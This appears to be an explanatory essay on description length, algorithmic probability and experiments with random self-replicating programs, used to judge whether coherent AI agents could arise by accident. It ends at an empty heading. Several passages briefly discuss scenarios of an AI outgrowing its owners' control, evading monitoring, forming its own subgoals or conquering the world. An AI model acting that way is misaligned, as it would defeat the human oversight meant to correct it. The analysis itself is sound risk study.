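# Description length and the accidental emergence of coherent AI agents

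## What description length is and how the argument from it runs

Description length measures how much information it takes to specify something. It equals the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest computer program that produces it on a given machine. Mathematicians usually call this measure Kolmogorov complexity. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s.

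Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used description length to ask how likely an AI agent is to arise by accident. An AI agent, roughly a system that acts to bring about some outcome, is a program, so it has a description length. If that length is great, it seems to follow that random code, a copying error, a bug or a training run gone wrong will hardly ever produce such an agent without a designer. The strength of this inference depends on what the length measures and what kind of accident is meant.

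### Programs as strings of bits

A computer stores a program as a string of bits. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough for one typed character, so a program of 100 characters is a string of 800 bits. There are 2^800 possible strings of that length, a number with 241 digits.

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, defines the description length K(x) of a string x as the length ℓ(p) of the shortest program p that outputs x on a fixed universal computer U, that is, a computer able to run any program that any other computer can run:

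K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A short program can print a string of one million ones. It needs only a loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. If a fair coin is tossed a million times, with 1 written for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program that prints the result is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence, so the description length is about a million bits. This is because there are 2^n sequences of n tosses but fewer than 2^(n-k) programs shorter than n-k bits, so fewer than one sequence in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is fewer than one in a million. But as the online introduction *Kolmogorov Complexity* points out, a very short program can print the first million digits of pi, even though they look much like coin tosses.

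No program can calculate K for every string. The notes *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) give a short proof. Suppose a program P could do this. Then a program V could go through all strings in order of length, apply P to each, and print the first one whose description length is greater than V's own length. But because V prints that string, the string's description length is at most the length of V, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds are easier to find, since any program that prints x provides one, and a longer search may turn up a shorter program. But the search never shows how much longer the best program found so far is than the shortest.

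When some information y is already available, we can use the conditional description length K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. For example, let y be the record of a million coin tosses and x the same record with one toss altered. Describing x on its own takes about a million bits. Given y, a program needs only about 20 bits to specify the position of the altered toss, plus a short routine to flip it. In AI, the relevant y is usually a dataset, an existing program or a trained network.

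The computer U is the reference machine, and description lengths depend on the choice of U. The difference is limited, because if an emulator of another machine V takes K_U(V) bits on U, then K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V) for every x. An emulator of some thousands of bits makes little difference for a string of billions of bits. The choice of machine can matter a great deal for a short program, since a machine with that program built in as a single instruction would give it a length of about one bit.

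This problem came up in a small play-money prediction market, *How many characters does it take to instantiate the smallest possible superintelligence*. Its creator measures length in Python, counting the standard library as part of the language and every other library as part of the program. One commenter wanted a bare mathematical language instead. The creator also had to specify an ordinary 2023 computer and a limit of 100 years, because some short programs already count as superintelligences in theory but would run far too slowly to matter. K does not include running time. Hutter describes a variant, due to Leonid Levin, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length.

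### Neural networks and training

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network has a fairly short fixed part, which multiplies and adds numbers in layers, and a very long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, which determine the output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random. As a commenter on the prediction market noted, a new network therefore takes almost no information to describe, because the program can generate the weights when it starts.

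Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. The computer measures the error in the network's output on some examples, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains the same network on a smaller set of examples, or on attempts at tasks that earn a reward, so that it can, for example, answer questions or write usable code.

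### Agents and coherent behaviour

An agent is a system that picks actions by their expected effect on some outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test of whether a system would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices for profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water very well, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is optimal only by accident.

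Thermostats are a harder case. A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would behave the same way if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew of the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a network by reward as an agent, but not, in general, the resulting network with frozen weights. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its own definition on theirs, and one of its three conditions is that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes.

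*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes a different approach that uses description length directly. An observer can describe a system as a device, by its rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the goal it optimises. The observer can then calculate from the system's behaviour which description is more probable. In the most general version, a device description of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^-ℓ. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. For the network that picked moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, the device description is a vast list of parameters, while the goal of winning at go can be stated in a few words.

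The goal is short to state partly because the agent description assumes the machinery for finding good moves without counting its length. An actual program would have to include that machinery, which Orseau and colleagues call an interpreter, though a single interpreter could serve many goals. Kenton and colleagues also object that the method is based only on what a system actually does, so it may class the rock in the pipe as an agent.

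Coherent behaviour keeps pushing towards the same outcome across situations and repeated runs. This is a stronger condition than having a goal in some loose sense. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a collection of objections to the standard case for AI danger by the research group AI Impacts, calls "goal-directedness" a vague word that covers several concepts. It argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking an interest in everything that might help achieve it.

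Three targets of quite different sizes are easy to confuse. A working program runs and does something definite, and it can be just a few characters long. A goal-directed program pushes some quantity towards a set value. A commenter on the prediction market proposed a thermostat in one to four lines of code, which meets this loose standard but fails the test in *Discovering Agents*. A capable program does something difficult well but may have no goal, like a program that translates between languages.

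The worry about accidental AI concerns a program that is both capable and coherently goal-directed. Estimates of how long such a program would be are little better than guesses. Traders in the prediction market put roughly three quarters of their probability between 10,000 and 10 million characters. Because there are so few traders and no real money is at stake, the width of that range is probably more informative than its middle.

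### The argument in four steps

The case that chance will not produce coherent agents runs as follows.

1. On a given reference machine, a program that behaves as a coherent agent needs at least L bits.
2. A blind process, which settles each bit by the toss of a fair coin, produces a given string of L bits with probability 2^-L.
3. L is large.
4. Therefore accident does not produce coherent agents.

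The probability falls very quickly as L grows. In the LessWrong discussion *Size of the smallest recursively self-improving AI*, one participant noted that a starting program of only 100 bytes has 2^800 possibilities. At 10,000 characters, the bottom of the range that the market's traders favoured, L is 80,000 bits and the probability is about one in 10^24,000. Repeated attempts barely help, because a billion draws a second since the Big Bang would make up for only about 89 of those bits.

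Step 2 is arithmetic for a single string. The other steps need support, and so does the move from strings to behaviours. Step 1 requires a lower bound on L, but an actual agent of a given size gives only an upper bound. Few informative bounds exist even for well-defined algorithms, as another participant in the LessWrong discussion complained. Many strings may also produce the same behaviour, in which case the relevant figure is their total probability (for a given output, this is called the algorithmic probability). Step 3 needs a number, which means little without a reference machine, a limit on running time and a standard of capability. Step 4 also assumes that the accident resembles a series of coin tosses.

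### Four kinds of accident

An accident, for the purposes of this argument, is any process that yields a behaviour nobody specified. At least four processes fit that description.

In the blind draw, which step 2 describes, random bits fill a stretch of memory and the computer runs them. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, so all L bits have to be right in the same attempt.

Copying error with selection starts from a program that already works. Copying introduces errors, most of which are harmful or have no effect, and the copies that work better leave more copies. Only one improvement at a time then has to arise by chance, provided that a path of useful intermediate programs exists. The participant who counted 2^800 possibilities stated this condition too, and added that neither evolution nor deliberate optimisation could find a program completely isolated from all others.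 Someone replied that proofs or clever algorithms might reduce the search space.

Selection also affects description length. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a tournament between organisms. Its rules determine the winner, so the winner can be no more complex than the tournament's specification. By contrast, a few million random changes to the biology would increase the description length, because an exact description of the result would have to list them.

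A software fault is a mistake in a program that people wrote for some purpose, so the relevant quantity is the conditional description length of the faulty program given the intended one. Suppose a programmer types a plus instead of a minus in the line that scores outcomes for a planning program. The planner still works, but it now steers towards the outcomes it should avoid. The conditional description length may be a few dozen bits, enough to specify which character changed and to what, even if the whole program is millions of bits long.

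The fourth kind is an unintended result of training. Gradient descent produces a network that does well on the training examples but also has some tendency its developers never asked for. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes one way this could happen, in which a system forms its own subgoals while working out how to achieve the goals people gave it. The outcome depends partly on chance, through the starting weights and the order of the examples, but it also depends on the data, the network's structure and the training procedure. Step 2 omits these last three factors.

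### The same reasoning, used to reassure and to alarm

In the reassuring version of the argument, a dangerous AI is unlikely to arise by accident because many specific conditions must hold. Robin Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, considers a scenario in which an AI agent outgrows its owners' control and its goals change radically. He puts the probability at much less than one per cent, because the scenario needs a sudden technical advance that improves abilities across the board and stays secret within one project for a long time. The system must also turn into an agent, and owners who test and monitor it heavily must fail to notice. Hanson, an economist, does not count bits, but his argument has a similar structure. Each further condition that halves the probability adds one bit, and a probability of one per cent corresponds to a little under seven bits.

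In the alarming form of the argument, benign goals are a small fraction of possible goals. If it takes B bits to single out the goals that people could live with from all the goals a machine might have, a goal drawn at random is benign with probability 2^-B. The more intricate human values are, the larger B is.

*The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a computational physicist sceptical of AI doom, compares two targets. The first is the set of AIs that have no wish to kill or enslave humanity. Pessimists stress how small it is, and the physicist answers that developers do not pick systems at random from the space of possibilities but build them to land there. The second is the set of AIs capable of conquering the world. Here the sides swap arguments, with sceptics stressing how rare such systems are and pessimists expecting development to head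 straight for them. The physicist grants that the cases are not exactly equivalent, and that one target may be vastly larger than the other.

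## Theory of random programs and the probability that one works

Step 2 of the argument covers only one particular string of L bits. To judge how likely an accident is, we need the probability that coin tosses produce any member of a set S, such as the set of all programs that behave as coherent agents.

### Tossing coins for a program

Suppose a computer reads its program one bit at a time, and a coin supplies each bit. A program p of |p| bits then comes up with probability 2^-|p|, and the probability of getting some program in S is the sum

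P(S) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all p in S.

This formula fails if every string of bits counts as a program. There are 2^n strings of length n, each with probability 2^-n, so the probabilities for each length add up to 1 and, as Özkural (2018) points out in *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem*, the sum over all lengths is infinite. The strings overlap, because coin tosses that produce 01101 have already produced 0110, and the computer cannot determine where the program ends.

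The usual remedy is a prefix-free machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. If 0 and 10 are programs, for example, all the others start with 11. Each program then has its own share of the possible toss sequences (half of them for 0, a quarter for 10), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1.

The restriction makes programs only slightly longer, because a program can begin with a code for its own length. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) uses a code that writes a whole number n in at most log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + 1 bits. This adds at most about 30 bits to a million-bit program.

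If S is the set of all programs that output a string x, then P(S) is the algorithmic probability of x, written m(x). *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives the example of a string of one hundred ones. If the coin tosses give the bits of the string directly, its probability is 2^-100, about 10^-30, the same as for any other string of that length. If they give the bits of a program instead, the string is far more probable than most others of its length, because a short program can print it with a loop.

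If S is the set of all programs that do a certain job, the natural measure of how rare these programs are is functional information, a term from biology. It equals -log2 P(S), so ten bits mean that one candidate in 1,024 does the job. The value depends on the distribution from which candidates are drawn. In these terms, the reassuring argument is that coherent agents have high functional information when candidates are generated by coin flips.

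### The coding theorem

The sum for m(x) includes the shortest program for x, so m(x) is at least 2^-K(x). Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that it is not much more:

2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^-K(x)

The constant c depends on the reference machine but not on x. In bits, -log2 m(x) equals K(x) up to a fixed amount. This result, the coding theorem, means that the infinitely many longer programs for x have a combined weight of at most a fixed multiple of the shortest program's weight.

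Padding shows why this is plausible. Adding n bits of junk to a program also requires bits that state n, so that the computer skips the right number. There are 2^n possible strings of junk, and each makes the program 2^n times less likely, so these two effects cancel. The bits that state n lower the probability further, by enough to keep the total over all n finite.

The constant in the coding theorem can be large, because the theorem does not limit its size, and changing the machine introduces a similar constant. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a passage in which Kolmogorov expected complexities measured on different reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this was precise enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*. But a 200-bit difference, which is trivial in the length of a novel, changes a probability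 by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60.

### Which way the bound runs

Let S be the set of programs that work, and P(S) the probability that a random program is in S. A working agent of L bits is in S, so its length proves only that P(S) is at least 2^-L. If the agent fills a gigabyte, P(S) could be 2^-8,000,000,000 or one in ten.

To show that accident is improbable, one needs a ceiling on P(S). If no program in S is shorter than L bits, and S has at most N(ℓ) programs of each length ℓ, then

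P(S) ≤ Σ N(ℓ) · 2^-ℓ, over all ℓ ≥ L.

The minimum length does not determine the probability of getting a working agent without the numbers N(ℓ). If every sequence of L tosses gave a working agent, the shortest agent would still have L bits, and the probability of getting a working one would be 1.

Many long agents can together be more probable than the shortest one. Suppose the shortest agent has 10,000 bits and there are also 2^11,000 agents of 20,000 bits each. Together the long agents have probability 2^-9,000, which is 2^1,000 times the probability of the short one.

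Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, compare the combined algorithmic probability of a set of strings with that of its most probable member. They prove that, apart from small logarithmic terms, the gap in bits is at most the information that the set carries about the halting problem, the question of which programs ever stop. No program can answer that question in general, and they argue that no process can generate a set that carries much information about it. A large gap should therefore hardly ever occur in practice.

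In the example, their result implies that one of the 20,000-bit agents has a description of only about 9,000 bits. A program that expands this description and runs the result would itself be an agent of roughly 9,000 bits, so the 10,000-bit agent was not the shortest. For any set that people could identify with a test they can actually run, the length of the shortest member should therefore be a fair guide to the set's total probability. This supports the reassuring argument, but the expansion may take an astronomical time, and Epstein and Levin warn that results of this kind often do not carry over easily when programs have a time limit.

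The ceiling is also impossible to compute in general. Hutter and colleagues explain that one can approximate m(x) only from below. A computer can run all programs side by side and add 2^-|p| whenever a program p stops with output x. The total rises towards m(x), but a program that is still running may add more later. Agents pose a further difficulty because no finite test covers every situation.

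A limit on running time removes this obstacle in principle, since a computer can run each program up to the limit, apply a fixed test and count the successes. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so a full count is practical only for very short programs. For longer ones, researchers have to use samples.

### A lower limit for general predictors

Few theorems give a lower limit on the length of anything that resembles an agent. The best known, in Legg's paper, concerns predictors. A predictor reads the first n bits of an infinite sequence and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

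The proof starts by constructing, for any predictor p, a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping each prediction, so the sequence is no more complex than p, apart from a constant. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits, its own description length must therefore be at least about n. Otherwise, the sequence constructed from it would be among those it can learn.

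This lower limit is nearly exact. A predictor of about n + 2 log2 n bits can learn all those sequences if it contains the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. Legg extends the limit to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring reward.

The theorem supports step 1 of the argument less than it seems to, because it applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. An agent can do well in one world without being that general. For example, a trivial predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, no matter how complex its beginning is.

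A second, more damaging result in the same paper is that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. Sequences that require a long predictor therefore take practically forever to compute. A short predictor is enough for any sequence an agent is likely to meet, provided the predictor has unlimited time to run.

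The short predictor would need a great deal of computation. After n bits of input, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. When n is 100, a single prediction takes about 10^60 steps.

Legg also finds that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold. For any complexity above it, there are predictors that learn all sequences up to that complexity, but nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor does so. For reasonable systems and machines, he puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits.

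### Short agents that run too slowly

Full-scale agents show the same trade of length for time. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises reward in an unknown world. The agent considers every computable environment that fits its observations, weights each one by 2^-ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the environment's description in bits, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits on one line, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes, but no computer can carry it out.

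*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) constructs AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run. It outperforms every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per decision. Its own program can be short because it needs only a fixed routine and the numbers t and l. But its running time is of the order of t · 2^l, so matching the best 80,000-bit program would take about 10^24,000 times as long as running that program. Approximations meant for practical use have not solved this problem, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes them as impractical.

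Levin search does something similar for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding a password that opens a file. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running all programs in parallel, giving each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^-ℓ of the computing time, and checking every output. If some ℓ-bit program solves the problem in time T, including the time to check its answer, the search finishes within about 2^ℓ · T. For a 50-bit program that takes one second, the search can take 36 million years.

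Hutter's own algorithm avoids this multiplying factor. For large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem. However, it adds a delay that is the same for every input and grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous". He also shows that the fastest program for a task is among the shortest that provably perform it, because a longer program saves at most a finite number of steps, though that number may be more than any real computer could perform.

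If running time is ignored, step 1 of the argument holds only for a fairly small L, because a routine that searches through all programs is short, and so is a description of what it should look for. Such a program would achieve nothing before its hardware wore out, so the estimate has to include running time.

Levin's version of description length takes running time into account. Someone who draws random programs and runs each for t steps needs about 2^ℓ draws to hit a particular program of ℓ bits, and so about 2^ℓ · t steps in all. Levin's measure is the logarithm of this number of steps, ℓ + log2 t. AIXItl's short program takes few draws to find, but it then searches through programs of up to l bits itself, so log2 t is at least about l. Its total on Levin's measure is therefore about as great as that of the l-bit agent it imitates.

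### What a regulator shares with its world

Asking what an agent must know can also give a lower limit. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does. Critics found Conant and Ashby's definitions too loose and doubted that the proof established the claim.

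Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, restates the idea in terms of description length. A world W and a regulator R are two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, while the world prints a record. A good regulator makes this record simpler. If the record has description length b with the regulator off and a with it on, the gap is Δ = b - a. The information that the two programs share is M = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Ruffini proves that, given the record, the probability of any particular pair satisfies

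Pr(W,R) ≤ C · 2^M · 2^-Δ

where C is a constant. If a regulator greatly simplifies its world's record but shares little information with the world, that pair is an improbable explanation of what happened.

Coin tosses are independent of the world, so the probability that a random program shares k bits of information with a given world is at most about 2^-k. If successful regulation always required a lot of shared information, this bound would directly limit the probability that an agent arises by accident.

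Ruffini draws nearly this conclusion. He infers that the probability of M falling k or more bits short of Δ is on the order of 2^-k. But his inequality limits the weight of each pair separately, and many pairs may fall short. For example, a world might print a million random bits unless it receives a constant signal, which makes it print zeros instead. A regulator of a few bits can send that signal. The gap is then about a million bits, but the two programs share almost no information. Each such world has a tiny weight, but there is one for every string of a million bits, and together they have substantial weight. A very simple program can therefore have a large effect on a world that happens to respond to a simple signal.

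Ruffini's thermostat example suggests that a regulator may need very little information. A simple on/off thermostat counts as one because it embodies a few facts about the room, such as that heating raises the temperature. He adds that his theorems only justify describing the regulator as if it had a goal and a planner, and do not show that it contains either. The result is most useful for capable agents in worlds without convenient switches, where success in many different tasks is hard to explain unless the agent has information about the world. A randomly drawn program would have that information only by luck, but training can take it from data, and the relevant quantity is then the description length given the data.

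### The choice of machine and of distribution

All these figures depend on the reference machine. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example. Let s be the record of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, its algorithmic probability is about 2^-1,000,000. A second machine could print s if the first bit it reads is 0, and otherwise pass the remaining bits to the ordinary machine. This machine can still run every program, but the probability of s on it is more than one half.

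The second machine looks rigged, and Müller tried to express this mathematically. The rigged machine needs one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to emulate the rigged one. Natural machines should therefore come up most often in a random walk where each machine emulates another chosen by coin tosses. But Müller proved that the walk over all machines never settles into a stable distribution. He argues that other attempts must fail too, because the mathematics doesn't determine which string represents which object.

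For agents the choice of machine matters even more. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much its behaviour depends on the reference machine. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that gives a high weight to an environment where any departure from the rule brings zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows the rule as long as it expects the rule to earn more than some small amount ε. Because it never tries anything else, it never learns that departing from the rule would not actually have this result.

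The machine that produces this behaviour needs only ten extra bits to emulate the ordinary machine when ε is one in a thousand. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to emulate it depends mainly on the length of the rule, and doing nothing is a short rule. Requiring reference machines to emulate each other with few extra bits would therefore not reliably exclude it.

Leike and Hutter obtain a similar result for a well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. On one machine AIXI scores close to the minimum, and on another the rule of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. The choice of machine therefore affects both how long programs are and which ones count as capable agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration can alleviate AIXI's failure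 to learn, but the measure remains just as dependent on the machine.

An ordinary computer with AI software installed is a real example of a rigged machine. If it already stores a trained model and the code to run it, a command of a few dozen characters can start an agent. On a bare processor, the same agent might take billions of bits. Anyone who quotes a length for accidental AI should therefore state what the computer already stores.

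"Random program" means nothing until the distribution is specified, and for any claim about what random programs do, one can construct a distribution that makes the claim true. The coin-toss distribution is the standard choice because it assumes so little. Özkural calls it only an approximation, since it gives weight to programs that are malformed or print nothing, and says that a realistic distribution would need a detailed model of how programs arise. One of his models builds programs from a store of common parts, as evolution does with genes. If an agent consists of 20 parts from a store of a million, specifying them takes about 400 bits, however long each part is.

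One defence of the phrase is to start from coin tosses, discard every program that fails some test, such as labelling a set of pictures correctly, and draw from those that remain. The relevant figure is then a ratio:

P(agent | passes) = P(agent and passes) / P(passes)

Both probabilities on the right can be tiny while their ratio is large. If programs that pass have total probability 2^-9,998, and agents that pass have total probability 2^-10,000, then a random program that passes has a one in four chance of being an agent. We can't estimate this ratio from the length of the shortest agent unless we also know how long the other passing programs are.

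### The budget of luck

If draws are blind and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is at most N · p. N attempts therefore make up for log2 N bits of functional information.

| Independent attempts | Bits of luck |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 20 |
| 10^26 | 86 |
| 10^50 | 166 |
| 10^120 | 399 |

A physicist has estimated that the whole observable universe could have performed 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. Even if each operation were a complete attempt, random guessing could be expected to find a specific program of only about 399 bits, or about 50 typed characters. If each attempt takes t steps, that length falls by log2 t bits, so slower programs are harder to find.

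This makes the lack of a precise value for L less serious. The reassuring argument holds whether an agent takes 80,000 bits or 80 million, because it requires only that the functional information of coherent, capable agents be well above 400 bits. At 500 bits, the probability that any of 10^120 attempts would succeed is at most 2^-101, or about 4 in 10^31.

Nobody has proved even this modest claim. It is very plausible for a bare processor, since no one has come close to writing a capable agent in 50 characters without a library to call on, though a simple thermostat may well fit. The margin also depends on the machine. Kolmogorov expected description lengths on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, which is as large as the entire limit. On a computer with a trained model installed, the command that starts an agent may be short enough to fit.

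The budget does not apply to copying with selection. Suppose a program needs 1,000 particular bits. Drawing them all at random would take about 2^1,000 attempts. If the bits can instead be found in 50 stages of 20 bits each, and selection keeps each completed stage, about 50 million attempts are enough.

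## Experiments that sample random programs

Researchers can estimate the functional information of a simple behaviour by generating random programs, running each one for a limited time, and counting how many show the behaviour. If one program in a million does, the functional information is about 20 bits. Most of these experiments look for programs that copy themselves, because copying is easy to detect and is relevant to the origin of life.

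### Replicators in a soup of random tapes

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with random programs and watched for self-replicators. They worked mainly in BFF, an extension of the deliberately minimal programming language Brainfuck. A BFF program is a tape of 64 bytes, or 512 bits. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers along the tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark the start or end of a loop. Zero is used to end loops, and all other values do nothing.

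The soup usually holds 131,072 (2^17) tapes. The computer picks two at random, joins them end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps, then cuts the tapes apart and returns them to the soup. Because code and data share a tape, a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The computer also changes a few bytes at random. Nothing rewards any particular behaviour, but a tape that copies itself over its partners becomes more common.

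Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected replicators by measuring how much a text compressor could shrink the soup, which barely compresses when its tapes are random but compresses very well when it contains thousands of copies of one tape. Replicators took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs (rounds of interaction), and the share was about the same without random mutation. They took over in only 3 in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs, which is long enough for a replicator present at the start to take over. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, rather than from random starting tapes or random mutation.

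If interaction were especially good at producing working code, figures for blind draws would understate the chance of an accident wherever programs can rewrite each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the original researchers, tests this with a detector that examines one tape at a time. The detector runs the tape next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations. It repeats the whole chain several times and counts how many of the 64 bytes come out the same. A tape that scores at least 48 counts as a replicator, though any threshold above about 20 gives similar results.

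In the soup, the first replicator appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average. Each interaction can change two tapes, so this amounts to testing 5 million programs. When Knierim and colleagues instead drew fresh tapes at random, with every byte value equally likely, they needed 29 million to find a replicator. The soup therefore needed about one-sixth as many programs, an advantage of about two and a half bits. But random draws needed fewer programs than the soup once the team changed how often each byte value came up.

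| How the random bytes were chosen | Tapes per replicator | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 2.9 × 10^7 | 24.8 bits |
| Frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 × 10^6 | 20.7 bits |
| Half instructions, half other values | 4.5 × 10^5 | 18.8 bits |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 9.4 × 10^4 | 16.5 bits |

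Even the first row is far below 512 bits, the length of the tape. Some 2^487 different tapes replicate, or one in 29 million, because a minimal copying loop takes only four bytes and most of the bytes around it can be almost anything.

The choice of distribution accounts for another eight bits, a factor of about 300. When all values are equally likely, only about 4% of the bytes are instructions, so most tapes have too few to do anything. The value 64 makes it easier for a program to set its two pointers exactly one tape length apart. People who knew the language chose these frequencies, so some of the information about how to replicate is in the distribution rather than the tape.

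A fresh draw replaces all 64 bytes, while an interaction in the soup changes only one or two per cent of them, so Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating random tapes slowly. With the best byte frequencies and one byte in 200 changed each time, they needed 1.9 million programs per replicator, still fewer than the soup. With all byte values equally likely, they needed 950 million, 190 times as many as the soup. With byte frequencies taken from the soup, they needed between 10 and 35 million.

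The soup searches better than unguided mutation at a similar pace. The 2024 finding that replicators can arise without random mutation still holds, since interaction also changes bytes. But a sensible choice of byte frequencies works at least as well without interaction, and Knierim and colleagues no longer regard interaction as an unusually powerful way to search.

### Appearing and spreading

The compression measure in the 2024 experiments detected a replicator only once it dominated the soup, and many never do. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one hand-written replicator into a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. Each time two tapes are run together, the computer starts at the beginning of the first, so half the time the replicator comes second and its partner's code may destroy it before it can act.

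This helps explain the short runs. At one replicator per 29 million random tapes, a soup of 131,072 tapes starts with a replicator about 0.45% of the time. If 22% of those replicators take over, one run in 1,000 should show a takeover. The observed rate of 3 in 1,000 is not far off, given the small numbers and the differences between versions of BFF.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to be assembled from simpler parts by cancelling any interaction that combined too many pieces copied from elsewhere. Even strict limits only somewhat delayed the appearance of the first replicator, but they stopped replicators from taking over.

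An estimate of accidental AI has the same two factors, the chance that a program appears and the chance that it then survives long enough to matter. In the seeded BFF runs, the second factor lowered the probability by only about two bits, or a factor of about four. Nobody has measured the second factor on a real computer, where other software and the computer's operators may stop or overwrite a stray program.

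### Counting every short program in Avida

Avida is a simulated computer for experiments on evolution, with a language of 26 instructions. Researchers have usually started it with a hand-written replicator because they assumed that chance would never produce one. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all 26^8 programs of eight instructions, about 209 billion, and found 914 that replicate. It found no replicators with seven instructions, and earlier searches had found none with five or six.

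A sequence of eight instructions holds 37.6 bits. Since 914 sequences work, the functional information is 27.8 bits, with no sampling error. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) gives the full count for nine instructions. For longer programs, Adami and LaBar (2015) took random samples in *From Entropy to Information*.

| Instructions | Length in bits | Programs tested | Replicators | Functional information |
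|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | 2.1 × 10^11 (all) | 914 | 27.8 bits |
| 9 | 42 | 5.4 × 10^12 (all) | 36,171 | 27.2 bits |
| 15 | 71 | 10^9 | 58 | 24.0 bits |
| 30 | 141 | 10^9 | 106 | 23.2 bits |
| 100 | 470 | 3 × 10^8 | 17 | 24.1 bits |

As the programs become twelve times as long, the functional information falls by a few bits and then stays about the same. Adami and LaBar explain the fall using the word "origins". One in 8 billion random seven-letter strings spells it. A random string of 1,000 letters has 994 places where the word could start, so about one in 8 million contains it. They suggest that the fall stops in Avida because a longer program is also more likely to contain an instruction that spoils the copying.

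The standard hand-written replicator has 15 instructions, or about 71 bits. If it were the only one of that length, 1,000 processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. Adami and LaBar found 58 others in a sample of a billion programs. Judging the rarity of replicators by the length of the known example would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of about 10^14. Judging the rarity of coherent AI agents by the length of a known example could lead to the same mistake.

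The length of the shortest replicator is a much better guide to the functional information. At 38 bits, it is too high by 10 to 15 bits. This agrees with the theorem by Epstein and Levin, which implies that the two quantities should usually be close, although a difference of even 10 bits changes the estimated probability by a factor of about a thousand.

Adami and LaBar also drew instructions with the frequencies they have in the 58 replicators. This raised the yield from 58 to 14,495 per billion, a gain of eight bits, the same as in BFF. Here too the gain depends on already knowing something about which programs replicate. Eight-instruction replicators came up at about 2,300 per billion with frequencies taken from replicators of that length, but only 158 per billion with frequencies taken from the longer ones. A distribution that left out the instruction for splitting off the finished copy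 would yield no replicators.

### How much depends on the language

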